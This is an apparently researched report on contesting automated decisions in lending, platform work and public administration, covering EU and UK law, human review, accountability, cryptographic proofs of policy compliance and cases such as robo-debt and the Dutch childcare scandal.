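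Even the students without AI rejected far more defective cases than the court did. They had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes for each case, so some of the court's failures may be due to a lack of time rather than ability. This is encouraging for a policy check. A reviewer comparing two dates with one rule has an easier job than a radiologist deciding whether an AI system has misread an image.

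If the bank's reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the real breaches among their 7,550 flags, they will correct 2,160, still over seven times as many as complaints would reveal. But 80 per cent is an assumption, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss flags without reading them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, so there is little evidence about what happens after months of routine work. The bank could measure its reviewers' actual detection rate by adding some known breaches to the queue and counting how many they catch.

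### Approving a decision without hearing the person

Even a perfect in-loop checker relies on the organisation's version of the facts. In the invented loan dispute, a checker would have compared the outdated credit score in the bank's file, 582, with the limit of 600 and approved that step. If the applicant's true score had been 610, the checker would have approved a refusal based on an error she could have quickly corrected.

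The same applies to facts that nobody thought to ask about. Chohlas-Wood notes that an AI system can't flag income from a job that an applicant never mentioned, since nothing in the file would reveal it. A missing fact can also help the applicant, like the private pension that a bank's model ignored. The applicant knows about it and has reason to mention it, but in-loop approval gives her no opportunity to do so.

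The self-employed woman who plans to work until she is 75 also disputes the rule itself, because she disagrees with the bank's definition of retirement. A checker that uses that definition will apply it to her and everyone like her, and report every refusal as compliant. The bank might take the absence of flags as proof that the rule was working well. Complaints are one of the few ways it could learn otherwise, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that a low number of complaints is weak evidence too, because people may not know the procedure or may fear being put at a disadvantage.

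That paper also describes objecting as a way to restore a person's status and dignity, which is a reason to hear people even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. On this view, two applicants who are both correctly refused are treated differently if only one of them could answer the case against her. Many people who lose a dispute want to know that somebody listened, though this reason may not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes.

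In-loop approval could make a later contest harder. If the woman complains, the bank can reply that it has already checked the decision. Running the same checker on the same file would produce the same verdict. An appeal after in-loop approval needs a different reviewer, who can consider new evidence and question the policy as well as the decision.

The bank could also send applicants the facts and the rule it means to rely on before it refuses a loan, and give them a few days to reply. This would delay refusals, and Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before a decision can lead to burdensome requests for documents. But most applicants would have nothing to correct, and the woman with the outdated credit score could point out the error before she lost the loan.

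## What the law requires when a person contests

Several European laws entitle an applicant refused by a bank to have a person consider her objection, even if the bank checked the refusal against its policy before sending it. Some of these laws also set deadlines, require written reasons or let people go to an outside reviewer. A policy check can meet some of these duties, but not all.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

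The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must provide at least three safeguards:

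- **Human intervention.** Guidelines from the European data protection authorities expect a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. A checker can help this reviewer but can't be the reviewer.
- **A chance to state one's view.** A checker that reads only the decision record offers no such chance. A dialogue does, but the prototype arbitrator of Ioannou and Michael recognises only the arguments on its list.
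- **The right to contest the decision.** A policy check is most useful here. It gives both sides a standard, and a finding of breach identifies the norm that the bank broke.

Adding an automated checker doesn't remove a decision from Article 22, because the model and the checker together are still solely automated. A decision does fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer has real power over the outcome. So if the officer considers an applicant's case properly but makes the same mistake as the model, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest the result.

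Courts look at what human reviewers could actually do. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A log entry that reads "reviewed by a member of staff" would therefore be very weak evidence of meaningful intervention. A useful decision record would also include what the reviewer saw, what the driver said in reply, and which outcomes the reviewer could choose.

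### Two rulings on credit scores

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say its staff had decided, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the applicant could hold neither to Article 22 of the GDPR.

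The ruling complicates a policy check because the evidence may be split between two companies. The bank knows how it used the score, but only SCHUFA can explain or change the formula. An applicant may therefore need a representative and a decision record from each.

The same reasoning might apply to the checker. If a bank's staff uphold every refusal that the checker finds compliant, they are drawing strongly on an automated verdict, much as lenders drew on SCHUFA's score. The Court has not ruled on such a case, but a bank whose staff never disagreed with the checker when answering complaints would be taking a risk.

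The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that made clear which personal data the assessment had used and how. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but a complex formula alone would not.

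*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that the Court described this as "a genuine right to an explanation" whose main purpose is to let people contest decisions. A certificate of compliance can't satisfy that right. If the bank tells the 52-year-old only that its refusal complied with the retirement rule, she still doesn't know which retirement date the bank used, so she can't dispute that date.

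The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An authority could similarly run a policy check on the bank's confidential records and give the applicant the findings without disclosing the model.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawyers had disagreed about when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. If a loan officer could make the same decision, an applicant can argue that automation is merely convenient. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer prevent a company from automating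 it.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied this change to the Uber case in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. Turki reports that they concluded it would strengthen Uber's position, because Uber could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The conclusion is plausible, but the proposal would have kept the three safeguards. Companies could have automated more decisions, so more people would have needed the right to contest them.

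The amendment may never become law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the amendment from its draft in February 2026. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists no change to Article 22 in its summary. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). As of December 2026, Article 22 is therefore unchanged.

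Another part of the package could matter more to people who contest decisions. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse some requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. Workers and applicants often make such requests to collect evidence, and without their files they have little chance of finding errors such as a wrong credit score. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers the personal data and information about the companies' automated systems that they needed for their claims. The Council's February draft was narrower than the Commission's proposal, but EDRi notes that it still let organisations refuse if they could demonstrate an "abusive intention".

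### A right without a procedure

The GDPR does not specify how a contest should work or what the applicant has to prove. In 2021, the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compared the GDPR's Article 22 with three other schemes, asking whether each sets out a definite procedure and a standard for deciding who is right. Article 22 is vague on both points.

The Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law on credit card bills, is much more precise. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Until it does, it may not try to collect the disputed amount. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived.

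Kaminski and Urban support a right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. They observe that American proposals have mostly relied on audits and risk assessments of whole systems. These can reveal that a lender treats older applicants badly, but they don't give any particular applicant a hearing. Kaminski and Urban also call contestation without explanation a "meaningless endeavor", as quoted by Metikoš and van Domselaar.

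American public employees can sometimes rely on the Constitution instead. *Designing for Contestation*, by Lyons and colleagues, describes teachers in Houston whose school district used a private company's statistical scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim that they had been denied due process to go to trial, and the district then settled. The paper loosely describes this outcome as a victory in court.

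A compliance contract could supply the standard that Article 22 lacks, but not the procedure, such as a deadline or a rule about what happens while the dispute is pending. It could also narrow the right to contest. Under Article 22, an applicant can object that a decision is unfair for a reason nobody foresaw. If the bank accepted only complaints that it had broken a norm listed in the contract, she could not raise that objection.

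### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority, and to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

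A policy checker could help these overseers by pointing them to the refusals that most need attention. It can't replace them, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. Article 14 also doesn't give the applicant a hearing, so an overseer may examine hundreds of decisions without speaking to anyone affected by them.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker, which often fall outside Article 22. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of ADELE, a pilot system that can predict the outcome of cases for Italian and Bulgarian judges. But Article 86 contains no right to contest, so someone who disagrees with the explanation has to complain to a regulator under Article 85 or find a remedy elsewhere.

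The Council adopted a separate omnibus law on AI on 29 June 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records, and it took effect in July. It moved the main duties for systems like credit scoring, including those in Articles 14 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed, so a bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until December 2027.

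### New rules for loans, platform work and the UK

A refused borrower has a more direct route under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. These duties apply even if an officer signs the refusal, because automated processing only has to be part of the assessment.

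A policy check would cover part of this review. It could establish whether the lender applied its retirement rule correctly, but the applicant could also ask the lender to reassess whether she can afford the loan. A private pension left out of the model's calculation could change that assessment without changing the result of the policy check.

The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps such as Uber. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026, and a worker's rights in practice depend on whether their state has done so. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A checker may therefore recommend a suspension but not impose one, even if the policy plainly permits it.

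Workers can also obtain an explanation of any decision an automated system takes or supports, and discuss it with a contact person authorized to deal with it. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals of pay, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and well-supported reply within two weeks. A checker's report that listed the norm, the facts and the result would be a good first draft of that reply.

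If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Robo-debt lacked this link between correcting one decision and correcting the system. Once a breach is found, the platform can search its records for other workers to whom it applied the same faulty rule.

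The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

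Under the British rules, as under the European ones, a policy check's verdict can help someone decide a contest, but the organisation still has to provide human intervention. British companies can automate more decisions than European companies can, so they may have many more contests to handle.

### Outside review under the Digital Services Act

None of these laws requires the first reviewer to be independent of the organisation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, adds an outside reviewer, and these outside reviews have taken place on a large scale.

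Suppose a platform removes a photograph from a breast cancer campaign under its rule against nudity, although the rule has an exception for health information. The platform must send the user a statement of reasons that identifies the rule, the relevant facts and any use of automation. This statement is close to a decision record with the rule attached. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows that the photograph was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, the platform must restore it.

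The internal complaint is therefore, in effect, a policy check. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. An automated arbitrator could sort the complaints and compare each post with the rules, but it could not run the whole system.

The user can also take the dispute to a body certified by a national regulator, whether or not they have first complained to the platform. The body must be independent and have suitable expertise. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding, so the platform may still refuse to restore the photograph. A user who wants an enforceable order has to go to court.

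The European Commission reports that certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. It also reports that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems over roughly the first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Very few disputes therefore reach outside review, even though it costs users almost nothing.

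The two rates don't show that outside bodies are better at finding mistakes, because people who persist may have stronger cases. Some reversals also reflect missing evidence rather than a bad decision. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, decides in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't provide the disputed content. This applies the principle that a missing record should count against the party that was able to keep it.

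Platforms must apply their terms with due regard for fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, so an outside body can accept that a post broke the platform's rule and still conclude that removing it was disproportionate. A narrow policy check could produce that result only if somebody had turned proportionality into a norm, and most of the judgment would then go into deciding whether the norm's conditions were met.

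### Lawful decisions and best decisions

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, distinguishes between two kinds of review, and the distinction is useful for judging these schemes. *Designing for Contestation* explains how both work in Australia. In a *merits review*, the reviewer reconsiders the facts, law and policy, asks whether the decision was the right one, and can replace it with a new one. In a *judicial review*, a court asks only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. If not, it usually sends the case back for the original decision-maker to decide again.

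A policy check is closer to judicial review, but the two are not the same. The table shows how the three might treat refusals by an imaginary state-owned lender that follows the report's example norms.

| Refused applicant | Policy check | Review of legality | Review of merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman of 52 who wanted a ten-year loan, refused because of her age | In breach | Unlawful, so the lender must decide again | The reviewer can grant the loan |
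| Ben, whose payments would be 30.4% of his income | Compliant with the 30% norm | Lawful | The reviewer might still lend, for instance because he has large savings |
| A self-employed woman who wanted a twenty-year loan and had no chance to explain her plans | Compliant with the retirement rule | Possibly unlawful, because nobody heard her | The reviewer can hear her and decide afresh |

In Ben's case, the policy permits the lender either to refuse the loan or to grant it, so a checker cannot determine which is better. In the third case, the decision complies with the policy, but the way the lender reached it may not comply with the law. The compliance contract could include a norm that every applicant must have a chance to respond. A checker could then confirm that the lender had invited a reply, but not that anyone had seriously considered it.

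The invented loan dispute ended much like a successful judicial review. The applicant's objection about gender did no more than leave the refusal unsupported, so the arbitrator could send the case back to the bank, which might then find a lawful reason to refuse again.

Public bodies can act unlawfully by following a policy too strictly. In a British case from 1970, the Board of Trade refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but held that an authority with discretion may adopt a rule only if it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A program that applied the £25 limit with no way to consider new arguments would have given the same answer as the Board, but would not have met the condition that made the Board's policy lawful. Private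 banks have no such general duty, although the new consumer credit rules give their applicants something similar.

### Whether an arbitrator can replace the human

An automated arbitrator can't replace the person that these laws require. If an applicant asks for human intervention under the GDPR, review by a second program doesn't satisfy the request, however accurate that program is. The same is true of the British rules, the review of consumer loans and the suspension of platform workers. The Digital Services Act leaves slightly more room for automation, because its ban on solely automated decisions applies to internal complaints and isn't repeated for the certified outside bodies. But the Act refers to those bodies' members and how they are paid, which plainly implies that people will run them.

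Human reviewers often miss errors, so it is reasonable to ask whether the law should keep requiring them. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the GDPR and the AI Act don't explain why people should be able to contest decisions. If the only purpose is to correct mistakes, a legislature could one day let a program replace human reviewers if it corrected more of them. If the purpose is also to respect people as participants in decisions about their own lives, greater accuracy would not be enough to justify that change. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a version of the second view, but they write about courts, where the case for it is strongest. Someone disputing a €10 phone contract might well prefer to get a correct answer within a minute than wait three weeks for a more respectful process.

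Current law already allows a compromise in which a bank could let the arbitrator reverse refusals by itself but send to a person every case in which it would uphold one. An applicant who gets her loan has no reason to ask for human intervention, and one who doesn't still has her full rights. The bank's reviewers would spend their time only on cases still in dispute. This arrangement suits disputes between one applicant and one institution, but it works less well on a platform, where restoring a post may harm the person who reported it, and that person can complain too.

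The human reviewer would also need to do more than sign off on the arbitrator's verdict. After the Uber and SCHUFA cases, a bank should expect to have to show that its reviewers had the applicant's reply, could question the policy and sometimes overruled the program. As a precaution, the bank could have reviewers record a provisional opinion before they see the verdict. If the self-employed woman brings evidence that she will work until 75, the reviewer would then have to consider it before learning that, under the bank's definition, she retires at 67.

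## What a verified decision contributes to accountability and audit

Suppose a reviewer finds that the bank broke its own retirement rule when it refused the 52-year-old a ten-year loan, and she then gets the loan. That settles her dispute, but whether the bank is held to account depends on who else learns of the breach and what they can do about it.

Scholars of public administration often describe accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied this idea to algorithms in a review of 242 articles. The resulting definition, which Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021) quote in full in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal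 Models*, allows for several actors, including developers and users, and for forums inside or outside the organisation. An actor may have to account for one part of the system or all of it.

| Part of the relation | In the loan dispute |
|---|---|
| Actor | The bank, with its representative as spokesperson |
| Conduct | The refusal, or the way the system treats everybody |
| Account | The bank's justification under the policy |
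| Questions | The applicant's objections, or an auditor's requests |
| Judgment | The verdict: compliant, in breach or undetermined |
| Consequences | A new decision, a fine, or a change to the system |

A policy check helps with the account and the judgment because it gives everyone a standard to argue about. It cannot impose consequences, which have to come from someone with power over the bank.

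It can also be hard to identify the actor. Poechhacker and Kacianka discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, the safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time, and the manufacturer's emergency braking system was switched off. In one of their three causal diagrams of the crash, the driver had no influence on the car's path, so holding the driver accountable would make no sense. People therefore have to agree on what caused an outcome before they can agree on who must answer for it. For a loan, the candidates include the company that calculated the credit score, the developer of the bank's model and the clerk who entered the data. An applicant shouldn't have to choose between them, because she dealt with the bank, and the bank can pursue its suppliers.

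### When the bank's own software judges

The applicant can question the bank but can't pass judgment on it, so someone else has to be the forum. If the bank uses an automated arbitrator like Ioannou and Michael's prototype, the program does pass judgment and can overturn a refusal. But the bank chose the norms, ranked the arguments and can switch the program off.

Wieringa's definition permits internal forums, so the arbitrator could help the bank's complaints department hold its lending department to account. But the bank as a whole would still answer only to itself, and the arbitrator, however accurate, would have only the authority the bank gives it.

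It makes more sense to treat the program as a tool that a forum uses. If a regulator or an outside dispute body approves the norms and rankings, receives the verdicts and can order the bank to act, that institution is the forum, even if the program runs on the bank's computers. If the bank could quietly change a few priority numbers when the arbitrator started overturning a third of its refusals, nobody outside the bank is holding it to account.

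### From one remedy to a change in the system

In Dignum and colleagues' scheme, an appeal can change one decision, while an audit can change the system. They don't explain how appeals should lead to an audit, but the reasons for each verdict could connect the two.

Suppose the bank's policy sets retirement at 67, but a programmer entered 60. In one year the system refuses 400 people only because their loans would end after they turned 60, though before they turned 67. If 40 of them contest the refusal and win, the bank makes 40 corrections and the other 360 people remain without a loan. The program uses the same age for everyone, so the first successful contest could have helped all 400 if someone had recorded why that refusal breached the policy and searched the decision records for others like it.

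If a clerk mistyped one applicant's date of birth, however, the bank can correct the date without investigating further. Fifteen such mistakes from one branch in a month would be a reason to examine how that branch enters dates. A single upheld contest can therefore justify an audit when the fault is in a rule or a program, but mistakes by individuals justify one only when they accumulate.

Moreira and colleagues suggest that organisations analyse patterns in contests to find weaknesses that a model's designers missed. This is useful, but many breaches draw no complaint, so an auditor also needs a random sample of uncontested decisions.

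### What an auditor needs

For each decision, an auditor needs the version of the policy in force at the time, the decision record, the verdict and the reasons for it.

The policy version matters because policies change. Suppose the bank refuses a woman in March under a policy that sets retirement at 60, then raises the age to 67 in April. A checker would correctly find that the refusal complies with the March policy but breaches the April one. Without a version number, the auditor may mistake one of these verdicts for an error, or the bank may report whichever it prefers.

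The reasons matter because a verdict can follow correctly from the arguments and still hide a breach. In the invented loan dispute, the verdict alone would not have revealed the bank's rule about "female obligations". An auditor who read the arguments would notice the rule at once. The auditor could then look for every other woman the bank had refused using that rule, so a dialogue can produce evidence for people who took no part in it.

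Auditors should count undetermined verdicts separately. If a bank reports that 1 per cent of its decisions were in breach and 30 per cent were undetermined, the share that complied is between 69 and 99 per cent, and the bank has not shown that it is 99.

### Proving compliance without revealing everything

Organisations sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. If a tax office published the signs it uses to detect evasion, evaders would learn to avoid them. Publishing a decision system's code also doesn't show whether the organisation ran it on a particular case. Cryptography can help with both problems. *Accountable Algorithms* describes a method for proving that a decision policy operated validly even when all or part of it is secret.

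The method combines two tools. A **commitment** is like a sealed envelope. The bank takes its policy π and a random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = Commit(π; *r*).

Nobody can work out the policy from the commitment *c*, and the bank can't later produce a different policy that matches the same *c*. A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model private. The company commits to the model and an auditor certifies it. Each customer can then get a proof that the certified model handled her claim.

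A bank could do much the same with a policy:

1. In January the bank commits to its policy and publishes *c*.
2. In March it refuses an applicant. Her data are *x* and the decision is *y*.
3. The bank sends her a proof that it knows a policy π and a number *r* such that *c* = Commit(π; *r*) and π permits decision *y* for data *x*.

The bank can always produce a valid proof if the policy permits the refusal, and has practically no chance of producing one if it doesn't. Suppose the policy in the envelope sets retirement at 67 and forbids any other use of age. The bank can't prove that the policy allows it to refuse the 52-year-old a ten-year loan because of her age. It also can't swap in a policy with a retirement age of 60 after she complains, because that policy would not match *c*.

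If the bank had committed to 60 in January, however, the proof would succeed. The technique shows that the bank followed the policy it committed to, whatever that policy was. Someone still has to examine the policy itself, such as a regulator who reads it in confidence and confirms that it matches *c*. Like any policy check, the proof also can't detect errors in the recorded data.

A secret policy is also a poor basis for a contest, because an applicant can't object to a rule she doesn't know. For lending, it would be more useful to publish the policy and keep people's files secret. Suppose Carla suspects that the bank approved someone very like her. The bank could commit to its whole log of decisions and prove to her, without showing her Ben's application, that the log contains no approval for a person in her age bracket with a similar income and loan. The bank might cheat by leaving Ben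 out of the log, but if every applicant gets a receipt, Ben can check that his decision is there.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so that the public can verify their integrity. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system in which nobody can backdate an entry. The system also supports "accountable deletion", which might ease the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting personal data.

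Commitments are especially useful for lotteries. If a bank drew lots between nearly equal applicants, rerunning the program would produce different winners, so no one could tell from the code whether the bank had fixed the draw. The bank can rule this out by committing to a secret number and then combining it with a number that outsiders choose. Computer scientists have proposed similar methods for the lottery for some US visas.

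The main obstacle used to be the amount of computation. An early project summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists scaling beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as future work. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit of a neural network that calculates credit risk. The bank gives the auditor a proof, a commitment to the approved model, and a digital fingerprint of the approved input data. The auditor can then confirm, without seeing the model, that it produced the scores.

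Luck and colleagues examined nine recent schemes for certifying that a model is accurate, that it is fair, or that its training protected people's data. None of the nine certifies that decisions follow a written policy. Certifying that should be much easier for a norm like the retirement rule, since the proof only has to compare two dates. Luck and colleagues also show that a model can be over 99 per cent accurate in an audit and less than 30 per cent accurate on new cases of the same kind. They recommend testing on fresh data that is independent of the model. A proof about each decision avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves later.

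### What people want from a contest

Few applicants would know how to use a cryptographic proof. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* gives some evidence of what they would want instead. In 2023 the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, nine of them in the Netherlands and seven in Spain. The interviews used a scenario from Amsterdam, which had planned a system to estimate the probability that a reported address was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not started using the system by January 2024.

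Each participant read an invented letter warning them that they had let their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. They then saw a sheet about the system, including a list of features that had raised their risk score, such as their street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

All the participants wanted above all to know why the system had flagged them, which the list of features didn't explain. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision, to judge whether they had broken it. A policy check can give this kind of answer because a finding of breach identifies a rule and the facts that violated it.

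Interest in the technology depended on what people already knew. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they didn't see how knowing would help them. People with more technical knowledge asked about the data. Only those with experience of fairness in AI expected to use information about how developers had built the model.

A policy check would meet few of their other wishes. They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to help them. They thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. Most would deal with their own case first and challenge the system itself only as part of a group.

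The hardest situation they imagined was a false accusation against someone who had never rented out the home, because that person would have to prove that no rental had taken place. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. Under that rule, an undetermined verdict would count against the operator.

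The participants were not typical of the people public agencies investigate. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they owned or rented homes they could let to visitors. None faced a real penalty, and a few said they would not have read the sheet outside the interview. Poorer people with less education would probably need more help than these participants asked for.

### Putting a number on contestability

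An auditor might also want to compare how well different systems support contests. The Contestability Assessment Scale of Moreira and colleagues combines its ratings of eight properties into a score from 0 to 1. If *s* is the rating for a property, *m* the highest possible rating and λ the property's weight, the score is

CAS = Σ λ · *s*/*m*.

Their main example is an AI system that helps hospital staff to interpret chest X-rays.

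| Property | Weight | Hospital's rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contests | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards for people who contest | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
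| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.551** |

The list is a useful reminder of what to look for, but the total score is hard to interpret. Only clinicians at this hospital can contest a diagnosis, not patients, yet the system gets more than half the marks. Moreira and colleagues call its safeguards minimal, but it gets full marks for them because the only possible ratings are 0 and 1. Points for one property can also make up for the absence of another, so a system with perfect explanations and records would score 0.49 even if nobody could contest its decisions.

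The weights are partly a matter of choice. Moreira and colleagues ranked the properties by importance and then chose one of many sets of weights that fit the ranking. Another set that fits is 0.16 for explainability, 0.14 for each of the next three properties, 0.12 for each of the next two and 0.09 for each of the last two. This set would lower the score of the system that nobody can contest from 0.49 to 0.39 and hardly change the hospital's. The chosen weights also give a transparent model over four times as much credit as an easy procedure, though the Amsterdam interviews suggest that many people would prefer the procedure.

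For now, Moreira and colleagues' scale works better as a checklist than as a measurement. They assigned the ratings themselves and acknowledge that the scale relies on subjective assessments. They don't show that two assessors would agree, or that a system with a higher score corrects more wrong decisions. They estimate that one set of improvements would raise the hospital's score to 0.927, but that figure includes full points for openness, which they leave rated at 1 out of 2. The total should be 0.867.

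### Compliance with a bad policy

The main objection to checking decisions against a policy is that a decision can comply with a bad policy. How serious this is depends on where the fault lies:

- **The bank misapplies its policy.** The policy sets retirement at 67, but the program uses 60. An ordinary check finds the breach.
- **The policy misstates the law.** A statute forbids lenders to assume that anyone retires before 67, but the bank's policy uses 60. A check against the policy finds the refusal compliant, and a check against the statute finds it in breach.
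- **The law is unjust.** The statute lets lenders refuse anyone over 50 for any reason. Every check finds the refusal compliant.

The main problem with Australia's robo-debt scheme was that its policy misstated the law. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. The government often divided the total by 26 and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

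Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, she would appear under the scheme to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she would get a demand for $5,850 even though she owed nothing.

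A check against the department's own procedure would have found this demand compliant, but a check against the legislation requires her actual income in each fortnight. If the government doesn't have those figures, the verdict is undetermined and the government has not established a debt. It conceded something close to this in a court case in November 2019, when it accepted that the information it had relied on could not show that the debt existed.

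The norm was easy to state, and people inside the government knew about the problem. According to the royal commission's July 2023 report on the scheme, departmental lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. From 2017, the tribunal rejected debts on this ground, but it did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal against them. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not resolve whether the scheme was lawful. A policy check with the right norm would have caught the error in the first week, but only if its verdicts had gone to someone able and willing to act on them. The commission recommended that the agencies identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior lawyers' attention.

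The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to classify. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and the parents had to pay the rest. If they could not show that they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a €300 payment might have to return the full €10,000. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials.

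Officials who reclaimed the whole amount were following the authority's policy, which agreed with the law as the country's highest court for such cases then interpreted it. In October 2019 that court reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. Until then, even an accurate check against the best available reading of the law would have approved most of these demands. Whether the policy misstated the law or the law was unjust therefore depended on how the judges read the statute.

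The tax authority also used nationality in a program that selected applications for closer examination. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A checker that examined only the final demand for repayment would probably have missed the discrimination, because a parent's paperwork could have a real gap regardless of why officials examined it. The choice of whom to investigate therefore has to count as a decision with its own record.

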